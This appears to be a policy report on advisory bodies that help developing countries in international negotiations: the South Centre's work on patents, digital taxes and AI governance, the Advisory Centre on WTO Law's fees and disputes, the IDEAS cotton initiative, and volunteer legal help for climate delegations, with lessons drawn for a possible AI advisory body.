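Governments could already get free advice on patent law from WIPO, which had far more money than the Centre. Shahsikant and Kapoori, of the campaign group Third World Network, argued against relying on this advice in a submission to a UN panel on access to medicines. WIPO advised health ministries on limiting patents, but 77% of its income in 2014 and 2015 came from fees paid through the system companies use to file international patent applications.

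In 2004 fourteen developing countries, known as the Friends of Development, began pressing WIPO to change. They complained that it treated stronger intellectual property protection as a goal in itself, and that it helped countries meet their obligations but not use their rights. In 2007 WIPO's members adopted 45 recommendations, known as the Development Agenda, which require WIPO to fit its assistance to each country's needs and to advise on flexibilities. A committee to oversee the recommendations started work in 2008.

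Argentina and Brazil had led the proposal, and hundreds of campaigners and academics backed it with a declaration of their own. The Centre contributed research and briefings. In 2002 and 2004 it had published papers criticising WIPO's plans for a treaty to harmonise the content of patent law, and Syam says this work contributed both to the Agenda and to the failure of the proposed treaty. The dates are consistent with that account. Musungu made a more modest claim in 2006, while the talks were still going on, telling Gerhardsen that the debate had already changed WIPO, whatever text came out of it.

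The first external review of WIPO's assistance, in 2011, found that countries rated its help with joining WIPO treaties highly and its advice on flexibilities less so. Staff still saw WIPO as the "guardian of the international IP system". The public consultation produced two examples of advice that went beyond what TRIPS requires, one of them to a least developed country. WIPO also tended to put every kind of intellectual property into one draft law, which a small ministry could hardly examine before parliament voted.

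Two examples do not prove a general pattern, and Shahsikant and Kapoori chose findings that suited a campaign. The reviewers could not determine whether the pattern was general because WIPO keeps its advice on national laws confidential. The South Centre's advice is also confidential, and governments would object if it were not. Confidential advice from WIPO is harder to trust because WIPO earns fees from the other side. Developing countries asked for more transparency after the review, but according to Shahsikant and Kapoori, the secretariat and developed countries resisted.

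The South Centre also now describes a "systematic erosion" of the 2007 Agenda, in which WIPO's bodies have stopped reporting on it and the independent review is no longer scheduled. An adviser can help states get a text adopted, but delegations then have to defend it in meetings for decades.

### Tax estimates for 85 states

The Centre has also done calculations for many states at once, comparing two ways of taxing large technology companies, which earn money in countries where they have few offices. The first is Amount A, the central part of the "Pillar One" proposal from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Amount A would let countries tax part of the profits of the world's largest companies wherever the customers are. In return, countries would give up the second option, digital services taxes, which take a few per cent of the revenue a company earns from local users.

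Amount A covers companies with worldwide revenue above €20 billion and a profit margin above 10%. A quarter of the profit above that 10% goes to the countries where the customers are, in proportion to sales, and each country taxes its share at its own rate. For example, if a covered search company with a 25% margin sold $200 million of advertising in one country, that country could tax $7.5 million of the company's profit.

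1. The profit above the 10% line is 15% of revenue, and a quarter of that is 3.75%.
2. On $200 million of sales, the country may tax 3.75%, or $7.5 million of profit.
3. At a tax rate of 30%, it collects $2.25 million.
4. A digital services tax of 3% on the same sales would bring in $6 million.

With those rates, Amount A would yield more only if the company's margin were above 50%. The choice is less obvious for a whole country, because Amount A also applies to drug companies and makers of consumer goods, while a digital tax can apply to technology companies too small for Amount A. Few finance ministries know what each of these companies sells in their country.

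The Centre made the comparison jointly with the African and West African associations of tax authorities. It covered 85 states, the combined members of the three bodies and the African Union. The Centre presented the results in Panama City in February 2025. Pooling makes sense here because the rules and the companies' worldwide accounts are the same for every country, and only local sales and tax rates differ. Each delegation could still get its own figure. In August the staff presented the results for small island states to those states' tax officials and diplomats.

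The South Centre concluded that developing countries could raise significant revenue by taxing digital services. It was not neutral, having published its own proposal for a UN agreement on such taxes in 2024. The best safeguard against bias was that, in a related study in March 2025 on revenue losses in Kenya, Argentina, Brazil, Colombia and Nigeria, its staff explained the method so that other governments could repeat the calculation. Governments also cannot tell from the figures how the United States would respond. Early in 2025 it had threatened countries that had digital taxes, and the Centre briefed the ambassadors concerned on their options. A tax would leave a country worse off if, for example, it raised $6 million but led to tariffs that cost $60 million.

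These numbers informed negotiations on a UN tax convention, where the Centre has probably had its clearest influence in recent years. In February 2025 states agreed to take most decisions by simple majority and substantive decisions on the convention's protocols by two thirds. Developing countries have enough votes to meet both thresholds if they stay together, so the Centre's coordination meetings were valuable. The UN's talks on AI rely on consensus, so a united group of developing countries can block a text but cannot adopt one if the United States or China objects.

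### Its work on AI

The Centre addressed the first session of the UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026. The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) opens with the view that AI is "first and foremost a development issue" for the Global South. It lists seven priorities:

1. Treat the data used to train AI as a sovereign resource, so that countries control how others use it and share in the gains.
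2. Pay for computing infrastructure, including through a proposed Global Fund on AI.
3. Expand partnerships that build skills, particularly among developing countries.
4. Make the sharing of knowledge and technology mandatory.
5. Promote open-source AI, which countries can adapt to their own languages.
6. Make national rules compatible without making them uniform.
7. Give developing countries and LDCs a real part in setting standards, "safety approaches and evaluation frameworks".

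Only the last concerns safety directly. Later in the statement, the Centre asks for institutions able to "test, evaluate and verify AI systems", but it does not suggest who should do the testing, on which models, or what a developer should have to hand over. It also does not mention frontier models or capability thresholds. A delegation could use the statement to support a general claim to a seat, but would have to find wording for a clause elsewhere.

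The emphasis is deliberate and probably reflects what most members want, but the priorities can conflict with safety rules. Once a developer releases an open model for download, nobody can recall it, so a state that supports the fifth priority may have to oppose a clause that lets regulators withdraw a dangerous model. Good advice to Barbados, a member that wants an emergency cut-off, would start by explaining this conflict.

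The Centre's papers cover international forums more than AI testing. *Engaging the UN Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence for the Global South* (Danish, 2026) asks the panel to study who can get access to frontier models, and to map where states discuss AI safety and whether developing countries are represented there. In a policy brief in May, the Centre complained that summits and UN processes overlap and sometimes contradict each other. It proposed that a developing country host the third Dialogue, since travel and visas for Geneva and New York keep people away, and that organisers set aside money for delegations that cannot afford to come.

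Some of this work has reached negotiators. According to the South Centre, the Group of 77 used the Centre's argument for a framework anchored in the UN to resist models of governance dominated by the major technology powers. The Centre's staff also suggested wording for the G20's texts on AI during South Africa's presidency in 2025, and the Centre is an observer in a UN working group on data. All of this is policy work, and Danish, who wrote or co-wrote much of it, belongs to the programme on sustainable development and climate change. Whoever designs an AI advisory body would have to decide whether the Centre should also test models, but the Centre would need to build that capacity almost from scratch.

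### Objections and replies

The Centre arguably has a political line as well as expertise. In its annual report, it devotes a chapter to "unilateral coercive measures", chiefly sanctions that a state imposes without UN authority, and calls them violations of international law. In April Cuba asked the Centre to keep acting with one voice, and Brazil wanted it to help shape a new world order. A government that depends on American goodwill may hesitate to be seen with such an adviser. Watal recalls that in 1990 governments in Latin America and Southeast Asia avoided siding with India on compulsory licences for much the same reason.

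Musungu answered in 2006 that the Centre has "intellectual independence", does not speak for its members, and leaves them free to disagree. Its publications partly support this. They include Watal's article, which concludes that India could live with TRIPS and that fears about medicine prices had largely faded. Members also disagree in public. In April, Colombia's delegate, clearly referring to Argentina, regretted that a fellow member had left the World Health Organization.

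The problem is sharper for AI because China, one of the few members that pay more than their share, is also home to some of the leading AI developers. If Malawi asked whether to support inspections that would cover Chinese models as well as American ones, the staff might well give an honest answer, but they would know that the Centre could face another deficit if one of its four generous payers took offence. The Centre has no good answer to this objection as long as most members pay nothing.

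Donor funding raises a similar worry, and the 2003 quarrel over the Commonwealth's adviser shows that it is realistic. Correa told the Council that the Centre seeks grants only for work that fits its mandate. Such grants can still determine which parts of the mandate the Centre carries out. Barbados asked the Centre to look for new funding that would "protect the Centre's independence".

The staff are also spread thin. In 2025 they worked on patents, pandemics, tax, investment disputes, fisheries, debt and AI, and attended 91 G20 meetings to support South Africa's presidency. South Africa pays more than its share and the G20 matters, but few LDCs have a seat there. Colombia asked the Centre to put the quality and usefulness of its publications ahead of their number. In its defence, the Centre has said that it does not want "a large bureaucracy" in Geneva and prefers to draw on researchers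 elsewhere. That arrangement works for a paper due in six months but is less help when a clause changes during an evening of negotiations.

The Centre's influence is the hardest claim to check, because most of the evidence comes from the Centre itself. Its annual report lists twelve of its recommendations that were taken up in the UN tax talks. Some, such as keeping to the timetable, would have had support without the Centre. Others are easier to trace. For example, the Centre proposed a UN database of comparable prices, which tax officials could use to check what companies charge their own subsidiaries. The idea then appeared in the negotiators' concept note of 24 October 2025, though someone else may also have suggested it.

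The same South Centre report acknowledges failures. Members could not agree on how to review TRIPS, which left the review in "suspended animation", and developing countries' other proposals on patents had little effect. The Centre urged binding duties to share technology in the Pandemic Agreement of 2025, but the final text calls for states to promote transfer "as mutually agreed", which a footnote defines as willingly undertaken. Delegations from developing countries had good advice on that clause and understood it, but they accepted it because the other side would not go further.

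## Legal advice from the Advisory Centre on WTO Law

The Advisory Centre on WTO Law (ACWL) works like a law firm for poorer governments. Its lawyers in Geneva write legal opinions, argue cases at the WTO and train officials. It belongs to its member governments and is independent of the WTO. The ACWL explains what a rule means and leaves the choice to the government, whereas the South Centre often recommends positions to developing countries.

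Governments need such lawyers because WTO members can enforce the rules against one another. A government that believes another has broken a rule first asks for consultations. If those fail, a panel of trade experts hears both sides and issues a ruling. For the WTO's first 25 years, the loser could then appeal to a standing Appellate Body. A loser that still refused to comply could face retaliation, usually higher tariffs. Every member has these rights, but few can afford specialist lawyers. According to the WTO's *Advisory Role on Legal Issues*, its secretariat must lend a legal expert to any developing country that asks for one in a dispute, but the secretariat also serves the other side.

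### The treaty and the endowment

Governments signed the Centre's founding treaty on 30 November 1999 at the WTO's ministerial conference in Seattle. *Frieder Roessler and the Advisory Centre on WTO Law* (Meagher, 2025) calls the signing the most positive outcome of that meeting. The treaty, the *Agreement Establishing the Advisory Centre on WTO Law* (United Nations, 1999), could take effect only after twenty governments had ratified it and the members together owed more than $6 million to an endowment fund and more than $6 million towards the first five years' running costs. It took effect on 15 July 2001.

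Twelve developed countries have supplied most of the money: Australia, Canada, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. They are not allowed to use the service. The United States and Japan have not joined. Income from the endowment now helps pay for each year's work, along with clients' fees and donations.

A member that leaves does not get its contribution back, which is useful because the lawyers regularly act against the donors. Australia joined in 2011, and ACWL lawyers then represented Honduras against Australia's plain packaging law for tobacco. Seven of the twelve donors belong to the European Union, which appears as the respondent in the ACWL's *WTO Disputes* more often than any other WTO member. An offended donor could still refuse to give more, and the fund seems to need more money. Trade officials in Fiji said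 that Britain and Germany had recently given about $1 million to keep it going, according to the Parliament of Fiji's *Review Report on the Agreement Establishing the Advisory Centre on WTO Law* (2026).

All members and the LDCs sit in a General Assembly, which adopts the budget and evaluates the ACWL's performance. It normally decides by consensus, and if that fails, a vote needs a four-fifths majority. A Management Board appoints the executive director, oversees the endowment and hears appeals from members when the ACWL refuses to help them in a dispute. According to the ACWL's *Organisational Structure*, developing countries nominate three of the board's members, developed countries two and the LDCs one. The executive director also sits on the board.

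The Centre's board members promise not to take instructions from any government. Four of the six whose terms began in 2015 were also serving envoys to the WTO, a job that required them to take instructions from their governments, so the board's independence relies heavily on that promise. Under the Centre's founding treaty, developed countries were to drop to one nominee after the first five years, but they still had two on that board.

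### Who may use it

Forty-six developing countries and territories have joined the ACWL, according to its *Members* page. Seven joined between December 2025 and March 2026, including Barbados, Ghana and Samoa. Some larger developing economies, such as Brazil, Argentina and China, have not joined. Another 43 countries, all LDCs that belong to the WTO or are negotiating to join it, may use the service without becoming members or paying into the fund.

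The treaty sorts developing members into three categories by their share of world trade, and moves richer countries up.

- Category A covers countries with at least 1.5% of world trade, and high-income countries. The treaty set their one-time contribution at $300,000.
- Category B covers countries with between 0.15% and 1.5%, and upper-middle-income countries. Their contribution was $100,000.
- Category C covers the rest, who owed $50,000.

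The board reviews the categories at least every five years. The original treaty placed Barbados in category B, but the country joined in category C. In 2024 the General Assembly reduced the contribution for small and vulnerable economies in category C, and Fiji's contribution would be 43,000 Swiss francs (CHF).

Australia and New Zealand offered to pay the cost of joining the ACWL for Fiji and other Pacific members of the WTO. Fiji's finance ministry supported the idea but warned that joining must not limit the country's right to bring or defend a dispute against any WTO member, "irrespective of any donor relationship" with the ACWL. The worry is understandable, since Australia is both an export market for Fiji and an ACWL donor. The plain packaging case is probably Fiji's best reassurance.

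### What a case costs

The ACWL's legal opinions are free. The treaty lets the board cap the free hours, but according to the ACWL's *Legal Advice* page it has never done so. The ACWL charges by the hour for its work on disputes, up to a maximum number of hours for each stage.

An LDC that takes a complaint through every stage would pay at most:

1. CHF 5,880 for consultations.
2. CHF 17,760 for the panel.
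3. CHF 10,520 for an appeal.

The total for an LDC is CHF 34,160. LDCs pay CHF 40 an hour, so the limit is 854 hours of work, more than half of them for the panel. The table uses the same 854 hours to work out the totals for other clients and for private firms, at the hourly rates of CHF 300 to 700 that Fiji's officials quoted for those firms.

| Client | Hourly rate (CHF) | Cost of 854 hours (CHF) |
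|---|---|---|
| LDC, such as Malawi | 40 | 34,160 |
| Category C, such as Kenya | 162 | 138,348 |
| Category B, such as India | 243 | 207,522 |
| Category A, such as the United Arab Emirates | 324 | 276,696 |
| Private firm | 300 to 700 | 256,200 to 597,800 |

A least developed country pays the Centre about 13% of what the cheapest private firm would charge for the same hours. A category A member saves little and could pay slightly more.

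Fiji's officials put the full price of a private case much higher, at CHF 1 million to 2.5 million. Even at CHF 700 an hour, CHF 1 million buys more than 1,400 hours. The ACWL's figure is a cap on the bill rather than an estimate of the hours needed, which probably explains part of the difference. If a case takes longer than expected, a private firm charges for the extra hours, while the ACWL absorbs them. The officials were also arguing for membership, and they had no bill of their own to compare because Fiji has never been a party to a dispute.

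LDCs can also get free help as third parties, meaning countries that are not suing or being sued but have an interest in the case and may speak. LDCs have rarely used this right. The ACWL asks such a country to name the officials who will help write its submissions and attend the hearings, so that they learn how a case works.

### Two clients on opposite sides

Developing countries often bring cases against each other, so both sides of a dispute may be ACWL clients. The treaty gives least developed countries priority for support, followed by the original members and then those that joined later. In practice, according to the ACWL's *External Counsel* page, the staff normally help whichever government asked first, and the ACWL finds an outside lawyer for the other. If the two want the same outcome, the staff can help both.

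When Guatemala challenged Peru's duties on farm imports, ACWL staff acted for Guatemala, and an outside lawyer arranged through the ACWL acted for Peru. The ACWL has made the same arrangement in two disputes between Panama and Colombia. Under the ACWL treaty's fee schedule, both sides pay 20% more when the ACWL has to hire outside counsel. A full case would then cost a least developed country up to CHF 40,992, even if it had asked for help before the other side did.

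The ACWL's founding treaty has no clause on who may see a legal opinion, although donors sit in the General Assembly and may be the target of the case under discussion. Any duty of confidence has to come from the staff regulations, which the General Assembly adopts, and from the lawyers' professional ethics. The ACWL's yearly announcements give the number of opinions and of countries that asked, without naming the countries or the questions. Clients of an AI advisory body might reveal which safety clauses they would trade away, so a confidentiality clause in its founding text would be a simple safeguard.

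### Opinions and training

The ACWL wrote 201 opinions in 2025, compared with 228 in 2024 and 180 in 2023 (ACWL 2024, 2026). It has written more than 4,140 since 2001. Fiji's officials thought that an opinion from private counsel would cost CHF 20,000 to 50,000. At those prices, the 2025 opinions would have cost clients about CHF 4 million to 10 million, though quick answers to simple questions would be worth less.

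The Centre gives three kinds of legal opinion. The first concerns WTO negotiations and committee work. The second assesses a measure that the client has adopted or is considering, often because its ministries disagree about whether the measure is legal. The third assesses another country's measure that the client might challenge. The second kind may prevent disputes, because a government can change a faulty regulation before anyone complains.

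Thirty-six countries asked the Centre for advice in 2025. Twenty-eight were developing-country members, about two thirds of all such members at the end of that year. The other eight were LDCs, down from 13 the year before. All 43 eligible LDCs could have asked for free, so cost cannot explain the low number.

The ACWL has helped in 74 disputes, about a fifth of all WTO disputes since it opened. Its lawyers prepare the client's case with officials from the capital and the Geneva mission, so that the officials learn the work. In the more intensive secondment programme, government lawyers spend nine months working on live cases beside the ACWL's staff. Seventy lawyers from 22 developing countries and 15 least developed countries have been through it, about two per country, which is enough to help a small ministry if they stay. Fiji's trade director told the committee that trade lawyers are hard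 to keep because other employers poach them.

### Advice on texts that are not yet law

The treaty establishing the Advisory Centre on WTO Law (ACWL) mentions advice on "WTO law" but not negotiations. The ACWL advises on negotiations as well, because a delegation needs to know what a proposal would do if it became law. *Assisting Developing and Least Developed Countries in Legal Aspects of WTO Negotiations* (Vidal-León, 2021) describes how the lawyers draft a government's ideas as legal provisions and work out the likely legal effects of other members' proposals. They do not try to influence the client's political position.

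To advise on the WTO's agreement on fisheries subsidies, which took effect in September 2025, the ACWL's trade lawyers had to study the law of the sea, fisheries law and the legal side of sustainability. This advice became an important part of their work, in both quantity and quality. An adviser on AI agreements would face the reverse problem, since most people who understand AI tests have never drafted a treaty.

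The ACWL's advice can also reach countries that are not its clients. During talks on an agreement on climate change, trade and sustainability, Costa Rica asked the ACWL whether the draft was compatible with WTO rules and received several pages of analysis. Officials from Fiji, which was in the same negotiation but was not then an ACWL member, later cited the analysis to their parliament.

The boundary between law and politics is fairly clear in trade because there are existing rules to compare a draft with. If Barbados asked whether a proposed subsidy clause would cover its fuel rebates for small boats, a lawyer could answer without knowing whether the minister wants to keep the rebates. If Barbados asked how many years of delay to demand, the ACWL could describe the delays that other agreements allow, but the government would have to choose the number.

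### Did it change who brings cases?

The ACWL's reputation is an unreliable guide to its effect. Fiji's officials told the parliamentary committee that countries had won three cases with the ACWL's support. But two of these, Antigua's case against the United States over online gambling and Brazil's against Canada over aircraft subsidies, are not on the ACWL's own list of cases, and Brazil is not a member.

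*Developing Countries, Dispute Settlement, and the Advisory Centre on WTO Law* (Bown and McCulloch, 2009) examines every WTO dispute from 1995 to 2008. It splits disputes with several complainants into pairs of countries, 415 in all, and compares how the ACWL's clients used the system before and after they first hired it. In its first seven years, the ACWL helped in 23 of the 144 disputes that members started, 19 times on the complaining side. In the same period, the United States brought 19 complaints and the European Union 21.

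Bown and McCulloch found that the Centre's cheaper lawyers almost entirely helped existing users of the dispute system do more, rather than bringing in new countries. Of 17 client countries, only Chad had never taken part in a dispute before, and it was a third party in Brazil's case against American cotton subsidies.

Existing users became more willing to litigate on their own. Thirteen countries used the ACWL to bring a complaint alone. Eight of them had never litigated one alone; they had mostly joined a bigger country's case or brought one jointly with their neighbours. Seven obtained a panel ruling in a solo case for the first time.

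Countries that used the ACWL brought complaints over smaller sums. Bown and McCulloch compared 11 complaints about anti-dumping duties, which are extra tariffs on goods that a government thinks foreign firms are selling too cheaply. The duties had cost exporters an average of $20.0 million a year in sales in the six cases without the ACWL, and $1.9 million in the five with it. One case over Argentine resins accounts for more than half of the losses in the cases without the ACWL, but the medians are still far apart, at $9.1 million without it and $2.2 million with it.

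The smallest case was Bangladesh's complaint about India's duties on Bangladeshi batteries. The exports had been worth $315,430 a year, so a private law firm's fees could have exceeded several years of sales. The two countries settled. Only one least developed country has ever brought a WTO complaint, according to *An Environmental Agreement in a Trade Court*, and that country is Bangladesh.

Eleven cases are too few to rule out other explanations, and Bown and McCulloch call the comparison "mostly suggestive". The clients chose whether to hire the ACWL, and countries with small cases may have been more likely to do so. The overall trend is also ambiguous. Before July 2001, developed countries started 172 disputes and developing countries 90. From then until the end of 2008, the figures were 80 and 73. Cheap legal help may have kept developing countries filing complaints, but their share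 rose mostly because richer countries filed far fewer.

Bown and McCulloch found that developing countries mostly challenged trade barriers that were easy to see, such as anti-dumping duties, which a government has to announce to the exporters concerned. They seldom challenged hidden ones, such as an illegal subsidy to a competitor. The ACWL may deal only with governments and cannot seek out injured firms, so a government has to know that something is wrong before it can ask for help. Bown and McCulloch suggest that subsidised lawyers could make this worse, because private law firms have less reason to look for cases that clients would then take to the ACWL. An AI advisory centre that copied this model would have the same problem, because a government that has not noticed an AI model failing in its hospitals will not ask a lawyer about it.

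Busch, Reinhardt and Shaffer (2009), in *Does legal capacity matter?*, measured legal capacity directly. They surveyed all WTO members about their professional staff, their organisation at home and in Geneva, and their experience of WTO matters and litigation. They combined the answers into an index and interviewed more than three dozen national representatives. Income per head and the number of delegates in Geneva, which earlier studies had used as stand-ins for legal capacity, were not strongly correlated with the index. This is another reason to doubt that headcounts measure what a delegation can do.

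*Legal Capacity and Dispute Settlement* (Busch, 2007) reported that 88% of delegations attributed the largest members' advantage in disputes to legal capacity, including money for litigation, while 48% cited market power, such as the ability to retaliate. *Does Legal Capacity Matter?* (Busch, Reinhardt and Shaffer, 2008) tested the legal capacity index on 1,321 anti-dumping investigations by 17 WTO members between 1995 and 2005, against firms in 33 countries. Countries with more legal capacity were more likely to challenge the duties at the WTO, and their firms were less likely to be targeted.

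If that is right, the number of disputes understates the value of good lawyers, because they also deter importing countries from imposing some duties. But the index measures a state's own legal capacity, and importing countries may be less wary of a government that has to rely on outside lawyers.

Later work is less encouraging about what lawyers alone can do. Wu, Wood and colleagues analysed pairs of WTO members from 1995 to 2017, using a regression method designed for rare events. They found that the main factors behind a complaint were how much the country exported, its economic power, the threat it faced and its ability to retaliate, none of which an advisory centre supplies. Bohanes and Garza, one of them a lawyer at the ACWL, conclude that the greatest constraints on developing countries are now domestic and that their own governments have to deal with them.

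Many countries have restricted imports of kava, a Pacific drink, since a German ban in the early 2000s. These restrictions are easy to see, but Fiji has never brought a case. Its trade director said the government has no lawyers qualified in trade disputes. Joining the Centre would give Fiji a free opinion on whether the bans are legal, but its finance ministry warned that government ministries need enough capacity of their own to use the advice.

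### After the appeals stopped

The United States blocked the appointment of new judges to the Appellate Body, and the last judge's term ended in 2020. A government that loses before a panel can now block the ruling by appealing, because the WTO cannot adopt a ruling while an appeal is pending and the Appellate Body has no members to hear it. A least developed country could therefore pay up to CHF 23,640 for consultations and a panel, win, and still have no ruling it can enforce.

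Some WTO members have agreed to send appeals among themselves to arbitration instead of the Appellate Body. The first such appeal concerned Colombia's duties on frozen fries from Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands. Colombia was the ACWL's client, and two of the three European countries are ACWL donors. The arrangement binds only members that have joined, so an adviser now has to check early whether the opponent is one of them. Lari-Williams (2026) reports in *The WTO's Tale of Two Dispute Systems* that ministers meeting in Cameroon in March reduced dispute settlement reform to a "footnote".

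WTO members launched 13 disputes in 2025, up from 10 the year before, according to MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says* (2026). But the ACWL received only one new request for help in a dispute that year, and it had four disputes under way, down from six in 2024. That one request is well below its usual share of a fifth of new cases, although a single year is weak evidence of a trend.

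The Centre's opinions have held up much better, because a government can learn whether a draft law breaks WTO rules without an appeals ruling. They are somewhat less effective as threats, because an opponent that knows it can block a ruling has less reason to settle. An adviser on AI safety agreements would have to be useful from the start, without binding rules or a court to enforce them.

### The version for investment disputes

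Foreign investors can often sue a government directly, before private arbitrators, if they think it has broken an investment treaty. Poorer states face the same shortage of lawyers in these cases, and the sums at stake can be much larger. In a special journal issue on the ACWL, whose contents appear in *New Issue (2021)*, Sauvant and Ortino proposed extending the ACWL's kind of legal aid to investment cases. UNCITRAL, the UN commission on international trade law, finished the statute of an Advisory Centre on International Investment Dispute Resolution in 2024.

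The new centre combines legal support in disputes with training for officials, as the ACWL does, and also gives poorer countries preferential treatment. Unlike the ACWL, it lets any state join and use the service, though LDCs and other developing countries get priority. Developed members therefore have their own reason to pay, but they also compete for the lawyers' time.

The ACWL's early clients were mostly complainants, who could choose their cases and drop the weak ones. In investment disputes, the state is nearly always the defendant and cannot choose the claim or when it is brought. This makes it harder to predict demand and to decide how many permanent staff to hire. Kabre and Ziegler were more hopeful than Bown and McCulloch about the effect on private firms. In *Private Counsel and the Proposed Reforms of Investor-State Dispute Settlement (ISDS)*, written before the statute was complete,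 they expected private lawyers to benefit, because the investment advisory centre would let them concentrate on assisting states instead of representing them.

On 2 December 2024, governments began a meeting on how to put UNCITRAL's planned advisory centre into operation. According to UNCITRAL's *The Advisory Centre* (2024), lawyers who had worked in private firms and at the ACWL discussed the practical side of the centre at lunchtime that day. Governments have to join and pay before the statute can lead to a working office. For the ACWL, this took more than 19 months from signature, and it needed $12 million in pledges before it could start.

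## Technical advisers in cotton, climate and nuclear test ban talks

The ACWL's lawyers wait for a government to ask for help, whereas the IDEAS Centre, a much smaller non-profit organisation in Geneva, went to four African governments with a negotiating plan already prepared. The four governments probably made more progress with it than they would have alone, but some of their own officials and farmers doubted that the plan was really theirs.

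### The cotton initiative at the WTO

Cotton is a crucial export for Benin, Burkina Faso, Chad and Mali. The United States and other rich countries subsidise their own cotton growers, which increases production and lowers the world price. In 2002 agriculture ministers from West and Central Africa wrote to the WTO's director-general about this. They were told that they had no standing there and that a member country would have to raise the matter through the proper procedure.

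That June, campaigners from Oxfam and the African organisation ENDA listed the governments' options, which included becoming third parties in Brazil's coming case against American subsidies. Negotiation had not occurred to them, according to Sneyd's doctoral thesis, *Globalization, Cotton and Poverty South of the Sahara*, which draws on interviews with people involved. Nicolas Imboden, the director of IDEAS, proposed negotiating a few months later and lobbied heads of state in the region until four governments agreed.

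Grossman's *Geneva-based NGO as an intervening variable in WTO trade governance*, a student essay that draws on a January 2006 interview with Imboden, explains why the four chose to negotiate rather than bring a case. Poor countries depend on the large WTO members and take a risk by accusing one of them. Few large members would change their conduct because an LDC had won a ruling, and if Brazil won, other exporters would benefit anyway. In a negotiation, the four could say they were attacking nobody and use their poverty as an argument.

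They submitted their proposal on 16 May 2003, and President Blaise Compaoré of Burkina Faso presented it to the WTO's main negotiating committee on 10 June. They wanted members to phase out cotton subsidies on a timetable and to compensate the poorest producers in the meantime.

IDEAS supplied research, draft positions, speaking notes and a good deal of organisational help. In July 2003 six European governments gave CHF 608,000 for the run-up to the WTO's ministerial conference in Cancún. The money paid for travel, a high-level meeting and an extra diplomat in Geneva for each of Benin, Chad and Mali. In 2004 a grant of CHF 2.65 million funded two years of advice and training. Sixteen interns from the region spent several months each in Geneva, following and reporting on the talks. When the wider trade talks stalled in 2006, donors added CHF 900,000 for another year and eight more interns.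 The three grants total about CHF 4.2 million.

The four states did win a place on the agenda. WTO members agreed to deal with cotton "ambitiously, expeditiously and specifically" within the agriculture talks. Heinisch (2006), in *West Africa versus the United States on cotton subsidies*, calls the challenge a watershed. Eagleton-Pierce (2012), in *The competing kings of cotton*, attributes some of its impact to the four presenting themselves as "competitive victims". They grew good cotton cheaply and asked the WTO to apply its own free-trade principles, which was harder for its members to dismiss than a request for aid.

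The four countries did not win an end to the subsidies, or compensation. Brazil sued, and in 2010 the United States agreed to pay $147 million a year into a fund for Brazil's cotton sector until it changed its subsidies or the two countries settled. The Carnegie Endowment (2010), an American think tank, pointed out that the four had asked for this and never received it. Some of the money could go to cotton projects in sub-Saharan Africa if Brazil and the United States agreed. Still, Imboden was probably right that the four could not have copied Brazil, which had won the right to retaliate against American goods and bought enough of them for the threat to hurt.

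Little has changed since. In November 2025, Third World Network reported US opposition on cotton ahead of the WTO's next ministerial conference. Calvo's *World Trade Organization Agriculture Negotiations at the 14th Ministerial Conference* still listed cotton subsidies among the areas where least developed countries might make progress.

Even abolishing the subsidies completely might not have helped farmers much. Sneyd cites an estimate that this would have raised the world price by 10.8% between 2003 and 2007. The economist Dani Rodrik put the largest credible gain at 15% and thought local traders could keep most of it.

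### Whose initiative was it?

Sneyd's main criticism is that IDEAS gave political help and called it technical. Imboden arrived with a strategy and promoted it to presidents, and later consultations with cotton farmers about what they wanted had to accommodate that strategy.

Two incidents support the charge. In July 2003 *The New York Times* printed an article under the names of the presidents of Mali and Burkina Faso. It soon came out that IDEAS had probably placed it on the word of Mali's diplomats in Geneva, without being certain that Mali's president knew about it. In September Imboden worked alongside the African delegates in Cancún, although several other delegations objected. Grossman writes that IDEAS had decided against negotiating inside the delegations, but also describes it as a kind of mediator that explained each side to the other. A client should worry about an adviser who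 also mediates, because a mediator needs the other side's trust as well.

IDEAS replied that the four governments had made the initiative their own and could defend it forcefully at the WTO. Sneyd accepts this as technically correct. Later events support it too, since the four are still pressing the case more than twenty years later and have added their own demand about tariffs on finished cotton goods. But an adviser can successfully hand over a strategy that was not the best one available.

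Switzerland alone paid for the first phase of IDEAS, and American officials, who took IDEAS for an arm of the Swiss government, pressured the Swiss. According to Grossman, Switzerland would then continue only if other donors joined. Several European governments did, which made it harder to punish IDEAS through any one donor.

Having more donors did not give the clients more control, however. In September 2004 several recipients asked why the money and activities were concentrated in Geneva, and the donors answered that this was necessary. Two years later the recipients wanted more attention to development aid for cotton, but the donors kept the focus on the negotiations. One person told the project's outside evaluators that the NGOs and airlines had benefited rather than the farmers. An advisory body can avoid much of this by giving the governments it advises a vote on how it spends its money,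 as the ACWL does.

### Lawyers for climate delegations

Small island states had outside lawyers almost from the beginning of the climate talks. The Foundation for International Environmental Law and Development (FIELD), a London group, advised the Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS) while governments negotiated the 1992 climate convention, and some of its lawyers sat on island delegations. Several other organisations now do similar work.

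Legal Response International (LRI), formerly the Legal Response Initiative, relies on volunteers and does not charge delegations. LRI (2025) describes a network of more than 160 legal experts in law firms, barristers' chambers and universities, who answer questions for developing countries and civil society observers. A few staff lawyers attend the annual climate summits and the smaller meetings between them. They talk to delegates in the corridors, answer the questions they can and send the harder ones to the network. The team had four people at a week of talks in Bangkok in 2012, according to CDKN's *Facilitation of legal advice to UNFCCC developing country negotiators*.

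The questions range from general to very specific. One client wanted a short overview of how the climate convention deals with human rights. Another asked how other agreements treat countries that leave the UN's list of LDCs, including how long they keep their special terms. A delegation with the answer could bring precedents for a transition period to a meeting, an issue on which the LDCs got less than they had hoped for at the TRIPS Council.

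LRI removes names from its opinions and usually publishes them in a free database once the negotiating session is over. Most questions about what a climate clause means are less sensitive than the disputes the ACWL handles, and publication lets later delegations use the answers without having to ask, and lets anyone check them for bias. The same rule would suit many questions about the text of AI agreements, such as what "appropriate evaluation" obliges a developer to do.

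Volunteers cost little and bring expertise that a small office could not employ. They also have other clients, and a law firm that advises a small island state may also act for an oil company. Anonymity then protects the client more than it protects the quality of the advice. LRI's donors have interests too. CDKN, which has supported LRI's work, got its money from the British and Dutch governments, and both negotiate opposite developing countries in the climate talks. The risk from donors is smaller than it was for IDEAS, because the delegations decide what to ask and donors do not pay for the volunteers' time.

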